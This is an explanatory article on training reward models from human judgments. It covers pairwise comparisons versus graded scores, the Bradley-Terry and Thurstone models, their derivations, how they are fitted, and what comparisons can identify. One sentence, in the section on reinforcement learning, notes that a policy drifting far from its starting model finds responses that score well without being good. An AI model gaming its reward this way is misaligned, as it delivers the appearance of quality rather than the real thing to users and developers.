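# Pairwise comparisons and graded scores as training data for reward models

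## What judgments does a reward model learn from, and what is it used for?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, meant to express how good the response is. Developers of AI language models build reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, although people can judge answers. The reward model learns from these judgments and can then score far more responses than people could read. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in three steps: train a language model that can follow questions, collect human preference data and fit a reward model to it, then optimize the language model against the reward model.

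Most developers collect judgments by showing a judge two responses and asking which is better. Another option is to show one response and ask for a score, such as 4 out of 5. Since the first experiments, people have argued about which method to use, partly because they confuse different properties of a judgment.

### From text to one number

A reward model is usually built from a language model that already predicts text. Engineers replace the layer that outputs the next word with a much smaller one that outputs a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a statistical survey, not Lambert's book of the same name), write the result as $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of numbers the network uses to represent the two texts, and $\eta$ is a list of weights. For the 7-billion-parameter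 version of the language model LLaMA, $\phi$ has 4,096 entries, so the reward is a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers. Training usually adjusts the whole network along with $\eta$.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a reward model's score as a preference signal, not necessarily a calibrated probability that the answer is correct. Lambert at one point calls the score the relative likelihood that the text is the chosen one. That is a bit loose, since Lambert's own equations produce a probability only after subtracting one reward from another. For a model trained on comparisons, a reward of 3.1 means very little until it is compared with the reward for another response to the same prompt.

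Other designs include language models that write out a verdict in words. *Open Rubric System* (2026) calls the one-number model the standard reward interface in RLHF but proposes an alternative, arguing that a single number hides which criterion drove a judgment. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, one-number models trained for the purpose ranked highest.

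### Picking the best of n, and training a policy

The simpler use is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the one with the highest reward. This doesn't change the language model. The experiments in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) use up to 8,192 candidates. Only the order of the rewards matters here, because doubling every reward leaves the same response on top. Identifying the best response is still hard. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the leading models on *RMGAP*, picked the better response of a pair about 70% of the time on average, and the benchmark's results show that finding the best of several candidates is considerably harder than judging pairs. In rejection sampling, a related method, developers train the language model to imitate the winning responses.

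The other use is reinforcement learning, whose word for the language model in this role is "policy". The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards responses that scored well. Then the cycle repeats. Liu and colleagues give the objective as

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

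that is, the average reward over prompts and responses, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from. ($D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty; the objective averages it over prompts too.) The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts far enough will find responses that score well without being good.

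The sizes of the rewards now matter as well as their order, because in an average a gain of 5 on one prompt outweighs losses of 1 on four others.

### One response or two, binary or graded

Most of the labels that developers collect vary in two ways. The judge looks at either one response or two, and gives either a binary verdict or a graded one.

| | Binary label | Graded label |
|---|---|---|
| **One response** | Approval or disapproval: thumbs up, thumbs down | Graded score: 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 |
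| **Two responses** | Comparison: A is better than B | Graded comparison: A is much better than B |

Reward models learn from several kinds of judgment. Chat products collect thumbs up and thumbs down from their users, and Lambert mentions a training algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, designed for such one-directional signals. Lambert's example of a graded score runs from 1, for a very poor response that is incorrect or unhelpful, to 5, for an excellent one that is correct, clear and notably helpful. Plain comparisons of two responses often allow a tie.

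Graded comparisons vary the most. Early work at the AI company Anthropic used eight levels between "A is far better" and "B is far better", an even number so that judges couldn't choose a neutral midpoint. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) let the judge enter any value between 0 and 1. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA, offered "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in each direction, with no tie, plus a separate option for pairs in which neither response was valid.

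A judge can also rank several responses from best to worst. A ranking of k responses contains k(k−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a ranking of four contains six. Like a single comparison, a ranking gives the order of the responses but not how much better one is than another.

"Comparative" and "graded" are separate properties of a judgment, but debates about training data often treat them as one. A study in which plain comparisons beat scores from 1 to 5 has changed both the number of responses the judge sees and how fine-grained the answer is. The common complaint that comparisons discard how much better one response is applies only to plain verdicts such as "A beats B", because a judge comparing two responses can also be asked how much better one is. The term "Likert scale", a name for ordered answer categories, adds to the confusion because it can refer to a scale for rating one response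 or for comparing two. As Lambert points out, the dataset records the judge's answer as a single integer either way.

Scores for individual responses and graded comparisons carry different information, even when the same people give both. Wang and colleagues had annotators first score each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and other qualities, then make a graded comparison of the two. The differences in helpfulness scores correlated closely with the comparisons (0.90), but annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. A five-level scale is coarse, so two answers can both deserve a 3 even when one is clearly nicer to read.

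However, much of what judges record never reaches the reward model. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes early projects that collected group rankings, or scores and rankings together, and then reduced them to pairs of a "chosen" and a "rejected" response because such data are easy to optimize. Anthropic's eight levels were also reduced to pairs. Lambert still describes this reduction as the most common practice.

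### Order, distance and level

Suppose three responses to a prompt have true qualities 1, 2 and 9. *Ordinal* information is their order. Qualities of 1, 8 and 9 would have the same order, so the order alone doesn't show whether the middle response is close to the worst or close to the best. *Cardinal* information also includes the distances between responses, which here are 1 and 7. The distances don't determine the absolute level, since 101, 102 and 109 have the same gaps, and without the level we can't tell whether even the best response is good. A response chosen in a comparison dataset may be wrong, and chosen only because the other response was worse.

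If a judge makes no mistakes, a single comparison gives only the order of two responses. A graded comparison also gives a rough distance between them. Approval gives each response a crude level, above or below a threshold, so it orders two responses only when the threshold falls between them. Graded scores seem to give order, distance and level together.

Scores on a 1-to-5 scale are graded, but treating them as distances is an extra assumption. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that a 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as a 1. Nor does anything guarantee that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. They instead collected more than 25,000 judgments in which labelers stated how much they would pay to go from one response to the other, reasoning that 5 dollars are worth five times as much as 1 dollar. The labelers only stated these amounts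 and did not pay them. The paper argues for cardinal labels but still collects them on pairs, so every label is a graded comparison.

The paper's main example compares two candidate models. One removes a dangerous medical error on a single prompt, an improvement worth 100. The other gives slightly nicer answers on two other prompts, each worth 0.2. The second model leads two to one if we count wins, but loses by 100 to 0.4 if we add up the values.

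The level of the rewards also matters when a developer compares them across prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each, from which a developer wants to keep five responses for further training. Keeping the best response to each prompt requires only the order of the rewards for that prompt. Keeping the responses with the five highest rewards overall selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose highest reward is 0.6. Comparisons are always between responses to the same prompt, so a reward model trained only on comparisons would fit the judgments equally well if it added 0.2 to all four rewards for the fifth prompt. The best of those four responses would then be selected.

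### Likelihood and the two basic losses

Training a reward model on labels requires an assumption about how the labels relate to quality. The standard assumption is that each response has a *latent quality*, a number that nobody observes, and that judgments are noisy evidence of it. The *likelihood* of a proposed set of qualities is the probability of getting the observed judgments if those qualities were the true ones. *Maximum likelihood* means choosing the qualities that maximize this probability.

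In a small example, four judges compare A with B. The first three prefer A and the fourth prefers B. If each judge had a 50% chance of preferring A, these votes would have probability 0.5⁴, about 0.063. A 90% chance gives 0.9³ × 0.1, about 0.073. A 75% chance gives 0.75³ × 0.25, about 0.105, which is the highest probability any value gives. Training a reward model applies the same rule on a larger scale. An algorithm adjusts the network until its rewards make the whole dataset of judgments as probable as the algorithm can make it.

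In practice the algorithm minimizes a *loss*, a number that is large when the rewards fit the labels badly. For a comparison with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the usual choice is the logistic loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

It follows from maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. For a graded score $s$, the usual choice is squared error:

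$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2.$$

The logistic loss on a pairwise comparison is 0.69 when the two responses have equal rewards. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response's reward is 2 points higher than the other's and rises to 2.13 when it is 2 points lower. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the loss, because only the difference between them matters. With squared error on graded scores, adding 10 to an accurate reward greatly increases the loss, because the reward is trained to match the score itself.

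A reward model trained on pairs with the logistic loss can assign a reward to any single response, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) notes. Pairs can also be used with other losses. For example, Whitfill and Slocum apply squared error to the difference in rewards, $\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2$, where $w$ is the amount a labeler would pay to have $y'$ instead of $y$.

### Why early work chose comparisons

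The preference for comparisons is older than chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games. Human judges watched two clips of one or two seconds each and said which was better, that the two were equal, or that they could not tell. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers themselves made in under an hour.

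They asked for comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, adds that people may struggle to say whether a single action by a strangely shaped robot is good or bad, and that asking for preferences is more natural. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied reward learning to text, using 5,000 comparisons for writing in a given style and 60,000 for summaries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on the theory of deep learning, still gives the rationale that comparing is often easier and more reliable than assigning a number.

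Liu and colleagues observe that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. That is plausible, and it is a reason to collect judgments instead of ideal answers. But it is sometimes given too much weight as an argument for comparisons over scores, since people who score answers don't have to write them either.

Christiano and colleagues report that, in the course of their work, they found people more consistent when comparing than when scoring. They also ran an experiment on the two formats in which a program that knew the true reward replaced the human. They fitted one reward model to the program's comparisons and another, by squared error, to the true totals. On the robot tasks comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely in scale that they were hard to predict. On Atari, where they had clipped the rewards to little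 more than their sign, neither format was consistently better. The program never made a mistake in either format, so the experiment tests how easily a network fits each kind of label and leaves open whether people are more consistent when they compare.

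## How do the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models turn comparisons into scores?

Plain comparisons can reveal more than the order of the responses only because judges are inconsistent. Judges disagree with each other and with themselves, more often when two responses are close in quality. The share of judgments that favor response A over response B is therefore evidence of how much better A is. A share of 55% suggests a small gap, and 99% a large one. The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models are two ways of converting that share into a gap.

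### Quality plus noise

Both models can start from the same account of a judgment. Response A has latent quality $q_A$, but the judge perceives $q_A+\varepsilon_A$, where $\varepsilon_A$ is random noise. The judge perceives B as $q_B+\varepsilon_B$ and picks whichever value is larger. A wins if $\varepsilon_B-\varepsilon_A$ is smaller than $q_A-q_B$, so

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=F(q_A-q_B),$$

where $F(z)$ is the probability that $\varepsilon_B-\varepsilon_A$ falls below $z$. Statisticians call $F$ the *link function*, because it turns a difference in latent quality into a preference probability. Its shape depends only on the distribution of the noise. If both responses have the same kind of noise, $F(0)$ is one half, and $F$ climbs towards 1 as A pulls ahead.

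Louis Thurstone developed this account in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) for things like handwriting specimens, children's drawings and lifted weights. An observer who judges the same pair repeatedly doesn't always give the same answer, and Thurstone concluded that the perception itself fluctuates. He took the fluctuations to be Gaussian. For a single observer, he regarded this as more a definition than an assumption. Perceived excellence can't be measured directly, so he spaced the scale to make the perceptions of a specimen follow a bell curve. The definition can still fail, because the same spacing has to work for every specimen.

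The difference between two Gaussian variables is also Gaussian. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the standard deviations of the noise on A and B, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two, the perceived difference has mean $q_A-q_B$ and variance $d_{AB}^2=d_A^2+d_B^2-2\rho\, d_A d_B$. The probability that it is positive is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{q_A-q_B}{d_{AB}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the standard Gaussian. Running the formula backwards gives Thurstone's law: $q_A-q_B=d_{AB}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is the share of judgments that A wins.

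In this general form the law has too many unknowns, because every response has its own quality and noise, and every pair has its own correlation. Thurstone worked out that even if all pairs share a single correlation, the problem can't be solved with fewer than five responses. He therefore listed five cases with different simplifications. Most people now use Case V, which assumes that all responses are equally noisy and that their noise is independent. Then $d_{AB}$ is $\sqrt2$ times the noise on a single response, for every pair. *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) chooses the unit so that $d_{AB}=1$, which makes the gap $\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

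Thurstone thought Case V suitable for rather coarse scaling and warned against assuming equal noise without an experimental test. A confusing response may well be noisier than a clear one. Independence is also doubtful. He pointed out that a judge in a generous mood sees both specimens as better than usual, which makes the correlation positive, while contrast between two specimens side by side makes it negative. When the judgments come from a group, as they usually do for reward models, he thought it safe to assume a bell curve only if the group isn't split by prejudices for or against particular features of a specimen.

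### The Bradley-Terry formula

Suppose now that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Write $v_A=e^{q_A}$. The probability that the judge perceives A as worse than some value $x$ is then $\exp(-v_A e^{-x})$. To find the probability that A wins, multiply the density of A's perceived value at $x$ by the probability that B's is below $x$, and integrate over all $x$:

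$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} v_A e^{-x}e^{-v_A e^{-x}}\,e^{-v_B e^{-x}}\,dx=\int_0^\infty v_A e^{-(v_A+v_B)t}\,dt=\frac{v_A}{v_A+v_B}.$$

(The middle step substitutes $t=e^{-x}$.) Dividing the top and bottom by $v_A$ gives $\sigma(q_A-q_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve that also appears in the logistic loss. Inverting this gives the gap in quality as the logarithm of the odds, $q_A-q_B=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

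Thompson and Singh gave a reason in 1967 why perceptions might follow a Gumbel distribution, which Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Suppose that an overall impression arises from many small stimuli. If the impression is their average, it is approximately Gaussian, and Thurstone's model follows. If it is the strongest of them, it is approximately Gumbel for many common stimulus distributions, and the Bradley-Terry model follows. It is hard to say which is closer to what happens when someone compares two written answers. Hamilton and colleagues also derive the Bradley-Terry formula from exponential, Weibull and Fréchet distributions, so a good fit to the model is not evidence that the noise is Gumbel.

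The formula is older than any of these derivations. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. His paper, translated in 2001 as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, starts from ordinary tournaments, where every pair meets equally often and the organizers rank players by games won. For uneven tournaments, he simply asserted that A beats B with probability $v_A/(v_A+v_B)$, as Glickman points out in *Introductory note to 1928*. (Glickman dates the paper to 1928; other authors give 1929.) Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952 without citing him, and Glickman thinks they may not have known of his work. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes their advice to measure differences on the logarithms $q$, which are the same kind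 of quantity as a reward.

### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce arrived at the same formula without mentioning noise. Suppose people who choose among three responses pick A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Luce's choice axiom states that if C is removed, A and B keep their ratio of 5 to 3, so that A now gets 62.5%. In general, the probability of choosing $i$ from a smaller set $S$ is its probability in the full set $T$, divided by the total for everything in $S$:

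$$p_S(i)=\frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k\in S}p_T(k)}.$$

Let $v_i$ be the probability of choosing $i$ from the full set, and let $S$ contain only A and B. The axiom then gives the probability of choosing A from $S$ as $v_A/(v_A+v_B)$, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

People's choices don't always follow the axiom. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known problem with it, the red bus and the blue bus. A commuter is equally likely to go by car or by red bus. Then a blue bus is added, identical except for its color. The commuter presumably still drives half the time and splits the other half between the buses, so the ratio of car to red bus goes from 1:1 to 2:1. The axiom requires it to stay at 1:1. Adding a near-copy of one response would cause the same problem when judges choose from several.

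For pairs, the axiom also implies a multiplication rule. Since the odds of A over B are $v_A/v_B$, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. Hamilton and colleagues show that this rule, which I. J. Good proposed in 1955, is enough to derive the Bradley-Terry model.

### One example, two models

Suppose A beats B in 3 of 4 trials, B beats C in 3 of 4, and A beats C in 9 of 10. Under Bradley-Terry, odds of 3 to 1 give a score gap of $\ln 3=1.10$ between A and B, and the same between B and C. The gap between A and C is then 2.20, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. The model fits all three results exactly because the odds of A beating C equal the product of the other two odds.

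Thurstone's model gives $\Phi^{-1}(0.75)=0.674$ for both the A–B gap and the B–C gap, measured in standard deviations of the noise in the difference. The two gaps add to 1.349, so the model predicts that A beats C with probability $\Phi(1.349)=0.911$, compared with 0.90 under Bradley-Terry. Even if the A–B and B–C gaps were known exactly, it would take nearly 3,000 judgments of A against C for the difference between these predictions to reach twice the standard error.

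The gaps of 1.10 and 0.674 are closer than they look because they are in different units. The noise in the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.81 under Bradley-Terry and 1 under this version of Thurstone. The last column of the table shows the Bradley-Terry gaps divided by 1.81, which puts them in the same unit as the Thurstone gaps.

| Share of judgments that A wins | Thurstone gap | Bradley-Terry gap | Bradley-Terry gap ÷ 1.81 |
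|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 2.20 | 1.21 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 4.60 | 2.53 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 6.91 | 3.81 |

With matched units, the two curves differ by at most about 0.023 in probability. The logistic curve is a little steeper in the middle and has fatter tails. Tsukida and Gupta note in their tutorial that Bradley-Terry therefore gives slightly smaller score gaps for win shares near one half and larger ones for shares near 0 or 1. They conclude, as do Hamilton and colleagues in their survey, that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice.

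The two models differ in the tails. For a pair with a gap of five standard deviations, Thurstone's model gives the worse response about one chance in 3.5 million of winning, and Bradley-Terry gives it about one in 8,700. Both figures are too low to be believable, because people paid to label hundreds of pairs will sometimes press the wrong button. But Bradley-Terry's figure is much less wrong, and this difference affects how strongly a single odd label can pull on the scores.

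### Fitting the scores

Real results rarely agree as neatly as 3 in 4, 3 in 4 and 9 in 10. Thurstone reconciled them by converting each share into a gap and averaging the gaps, which Frederick Mosteller later showed to be a least-squares fit. In the example, this method spaces the three responses 0.65 apart. It fails when one response has won every trial against another, because $\Phi^{-1}(1)$ is infinite. This happens with every pair if each pair is judged only once.

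Maximum likelihood avoids converting shares into gaps. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times that $i$ beat $j$, the task is to choose the qualities that maximize

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\log F(q_i-q_j).$$

Fitting Thurstone's model to all three pairs of the example together gives gaps of about 0.65, slightly below the 0.674 from A–B or B–C alone. The fitted probabilities are 0.742 for A–B, 0.742 for B–C and 0.903 for A–C. The Bradley-Terry gaps stay at 1.10 because the probabilities they give already match the observed share for every pair.

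This optimization problem is easy for both models because the negative of the sum is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't also a global one. Under Bradley-Terry, each comparison contributes $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the winner's score minus the loser's. The slope of this function is $-(1-\sigma(z))$, and its second derivative is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is always positive. Tsukida and Gupta prove convexity for Thurstone's model, and Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, prove it for a wider family that contains Bradley-Terry. Since only differences between scores matter, the fit needs a convention, such as making the scores sum to zero. There is then a single best set of scores, provided that a finite solution exists, which depends on who has beaten whom.

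At that best set of scores, Bradley-Terry has a property that makes it easier to understand. Consider how the log-likelihood changes as $q_A$ increases. Every win of A over $j$ contributes $1-p_{Aj}$, where $p_{Aj}$ is the fitted probability of a win, and every loss contributes $-p_{Aj}$. Adding these up and setting the total to zero gives

$$\sum_j w_{Aj}=\sum_j n_{Aj}\,p_{Aj},$$

where $n_{Aj}$ is the number of times that judges compared A with $j$. The left side is the number of comparisons that A won, and the right side is the number that the model would expect A to win against those opponents. In the example A won 12 of its 14 comparisons, and the fitted probabilities give $4\times0.75+10\times0.90=12$. For B both sides are 4, and for C both are 2. Thurstone's model comes close but has no such rule: its fit expects 11.995 wins for A.

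The fitted scores reproduce each response's total wins even when they don't reproduce the results for individual pairs. Suppose that A had beaten C in only 6 of 10 trials, with the other results unchanged. A now has 9 wins. Score gaps of 0.345 between A and B and between B and C reproduce this total, and they predict 0.585 for A over B, 0.585 for B over C and 0.666 for A over C. None of these predictions match the observed shares (0.75, 0.75 and 0.60), but each response still has the right number of expected wins. Once we know how often each pair met, the Bradley-Terry scores depend only on how many comparisons each response won, not on which opponents it beat. Hamilton and colleagues show that the expected wins also lead back to Bradley-Terry, because its preference probabilities have the highest entropy of all the sets that give the right expected wins, which roughly means that they add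 the fewest further assumptions.

No formula gives the scores directly when there are more than two responses, so an algorithm has to search for them. Zermelo's method repeatedly replaces each strength $v_i$ by

$$\frac{\text{wins of } i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(v_i+v_j)}.$$

*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) restates the guarantee that this reaches the solution from any positive starting point. It can be slow, however. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same condition into another update,

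$$\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j/(v_i+v_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(v_i+v_j)},$$

which reaches the same answer, in some cases more than a hundred times faster. The difference shows up even with three responses. If all the strengths start at 1, a single pass of Zermelo's method over the original example puts the odds of A over C at 4.8 to 1, and a single pass of Newman's puts them at 8.1 to 1. The correct value is 9.

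### From a table of scores to a reward model

The methods described so far produce a table with one score per response. A table of scores is enough to rank chess players or language models, since each competes many times. It is of little use for training a language model, because the model keeps writing new responses, and a response has no score until somebody has compared it with another.

A reward model replaces the table with a function. The quality $q$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$ becomes $r_\theta(x,y)$, the output of a neural network with weights $\theta$, and the probability that a judge chooses $y_c$ over $y_r$ becomes

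$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r)=\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

The network scores every response with the same weights, so training on a judgment about one pair also changes the rewards of other texts that the network represents in a similar way. Fang and colleagues write that learning a shared function makes it possible to predict preferences for prompts and responses that nobody has judged. The accuracy of those predictions depends on the network and the data, and is not guaranteed by the Bradley-Terry formula.

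If the judgments are independent, the likelihood of the dataset is the product of these probabilities over all comparisons. Its negative logarithm is a sum, to which each comparison contributes the logistic loss:

$$L=-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r).$$

To get the gradient, take the slope of $-\log\sigma$, which is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, and apply the chain rule:

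$$\nabla_\theta L=-\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_c)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

The second bracket is the direction in weight space that raises the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected one's, and training moves the weights in that direction. The first bracket determines how far they move. It is the probability the model gave to the rejected response being preferred, which is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, 0.12 when the chosen response is 2 points ahead, and 0.0067 when it is 5 points ahead. Other things being equal, about 75 pairs with a 5-point lead move the weights only as far as one tied pair. A dataset full of easy comparisons therefore stops changing the model much fairly early in training, however large the dataset is.

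Two facts about the table of scores change here. The loss is still convex in the rewards, but it isn't convex in the weights of a deep network, so training no longer comes with a guarantee of finding the best solution. And the rule about wins takes a new form. Most responses appear in only one or two comparisons, and the network cannot adjust each reward separately. What it can adjust includes the final list of weights $\eta$, which multiplies the network's internal features $\phi(x,y)$. If training really reaches a minimum with respect to $\eta$, with no extra penalty on its size, then setting the gradient to zero gives

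$$\sum \phi(x,y_c)=\sum\big[\sigma(\Delta)\,\phi(x,y_c)+(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\phi(x,y_r)\big],$$

with both sums running over all comparisons. The features of the winning responses add up to what the model would expect of the winners. If one of those features happened to be length, for example, the average length of the chosen responses would exactly match the model's prediction.

Pairs that the model ranks wrongly get the most weight. If the response that the judge rejected is 5 points ahead, the multiplier is 0.993. Such a pair may be just what the model needs to learn from, or the judge may have clicked on the wrong response, and the loss treats both cases alike. The Bradley-Terry multiplier can never exceed 1. With Gaussian noise, the multiplier has no upper limit and grows roughly in proportion to the size of the error. For a pair that is wrong by five standard deviations, it is about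 5.2, compared with 1.8 for Bradley-Terry rescaled to the same unit. Fageot and colleagues prove a related result for tables of scores. If the qualities have a Gaussian prior, one additional Bradley-Terry comparison can shift the fitted scores only by a limited amount. They consider this important for online platforms because misclicks are so common there.

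## When do comparisons reveal the true quality order?

A fitting algorithm returns scores even when the judgments don't determine them. A quantity is *identified* if only one value of it would fit unlimited data. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) applies this test to preference models by examining whether an infinite, exhaustive set of preferences contains enough information to infer a reward that leads to the same behavior as the true one. If the set doesn't, more labels of the same kind won't help.

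Unlimited data here means knowing the exact preference probability for every pair that judges compare, and nothing about the other pairs. How much we can infer about quality from these probabilities depends on our assumptions.

### Majorities and the order

The weakest useful assumption is that the better of two responses wins more than half the time. If 52% of judgments favor A over B, then A is better, and enough judgments of that pair will show it. The noise can otherwise take any form and can differ from pair to pair. If A beats B and B beats C in most judgments, then A is better than C, even if nobody compares them directly. But if A and C both beat B, those results don't determine which of A and C is better.

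Comparisons alone can't confirm that judges tend to prefer the better answer. If most judges reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the data will still identify an order, with no sign of a problem, but that order will reflect what judges like rather than the quality of the answers.

Comparisons can show whether the majorities are consistent with each other. Write $p_{AB}$ for the probability that A beats B. The condition to check is *weak stochastic transitivity*, which Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, defines for any three responses as

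$$p_{AB}\ge\tfrac12 \ \text{ and } \ p_{BC}\ge\tfrac12 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{AC}\ge\tfrac12.$$

If the majority preferences between pairs are transitive, they form a ranking, possibly with ties. If they are not, no ranking agrees with all of them, which is one way preferences can fail to fit a single score.

Most tests of transitivity look for violations, so a dataset can pass simply because it is too small to reveal any. Toyoda's test accepts transitivity only when the data support it. If judges compare each pair of three responses 100 times, majorities of 60 to 40 that all agree with one ranking fall just short of the 5% significance level by Toyoda's formula, while majorities of 61 to 39 reach it. The test requires the same number of judgments for every pair, so it cannot be used on most reward-model data, where most pairs have no judgments at all. Toyoda leaves sparse and uneven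 designs to future work.

### From an order to distances

*Strong stochastic transitivity* requires more than a majority. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two probabilities:

$$p_{AC}\ge\max(p_{AB},\,p_{BC}).$$

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time. The majorities give the order A, B, C, so the weak condition holds. The strong condition fails because it requires A to beat C at least 90% of the time. Thurstone's general model produces these figures if A is about four times as noisy as B and C. A is the best response on average, but judges' perceptions of it vary so much that it loses to C 25% of the time.

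Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, state the strong condition in a more useful form: there is an order in which a higher response does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. This form can rank two responses when majority preferences alone cannot. If A beats B 80% of the time and C beats B 65% of the time, then A ranks above C, although nobody compared the two. The inference can fail if the condition doesn't hold. In the example with the noisy response, B does better against C than A does, so the same reasoning would rank B above A, even though A beats B.

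Every model with a link function satisfies the strong condition. If $q_A>q_B$, then $q_A-q_K>q_B-q_K$ for every opponent K, and a larger difference never lowers the chance of winning. The converse is false, as Shah and colleagues show with four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometers per liter and rank in the same order for comfort. A buyer always takes a car that is more economical by at least 10 kilometers per liter, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some noise. Car 1 beats car 2 in 6 of 8 choices and car 3 beats car 4 in 5 of 8, so with any link function the gap between 1 and 2 exceeds the gap between 3 and 4. Adding the gap between 2 and 3 to both shows that the gap between 1 and 3 must exceed the gap between 2 and 4. But car 2 always beats car 4, while car 1 beats car 3 in only 7 of 8 choices, so no set of scores reproduces these probabilities even though the order of the cars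 is clear.

If a single link function applies and we know which one, we can invert it to recover the distances in quality between responses. These distances are measured in units of the judges' noise, so a gap of 1 describes how reliably people tell two responses apart, which may not match anyone's idea of how much better one of them is.

Even then, no set of comparisons can determine the absolute level of quality. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves this for a model in which responses also differ in how noisy they are, and removes the ambiguity by adding labels on individual responses.

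| Assumption | What unlimited comparisons identify | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The better response wins more than half the time | The order of every compared pair, and of pairs joined by a chain of majorities | The order of other pairs; all distances |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | Also the order of two responses that win different shares against a shared opponent | All distances |
| One link function of unknown shape | Also which of two gaps is larger, if their win shares differ | The sizes of the gaps |
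| A known link function and a connected comparison graph | Every distance | One constant added to all qualities |

### A connected graph and finite scores

The *comparison graph* has a point for each response and a line between every two responses that judges compared. It is connected if a path of lines joins any response to any other. Fang and colleagues state that a connected graph is enough to identify Bradley-Terry scores, once a convention fixes the constant that can be added to every score. This is because score differences add up along a path, so the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C gives the difference between A and C. If the graph falls into two pieces, adding 10 to every score in one piece doesn't change the probability of any comparison in the data, so the data can't determine how responses in one piece rank against those in the other.

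With a finite dataset, maximum likelihood can also push two responses' scores apart without limit. Suppose judges compared A with B four times and A won every time. The Bradley-Terry probability of this result is 0.60 with a score gap of 2, 0.97 with a gap of 5, and 0.9998 with a gap of 10, and a larger gap always fits better. The labels give an order but very little information about the distance, since a response that wins only 70% of judgments would still win all four 24% of the time.

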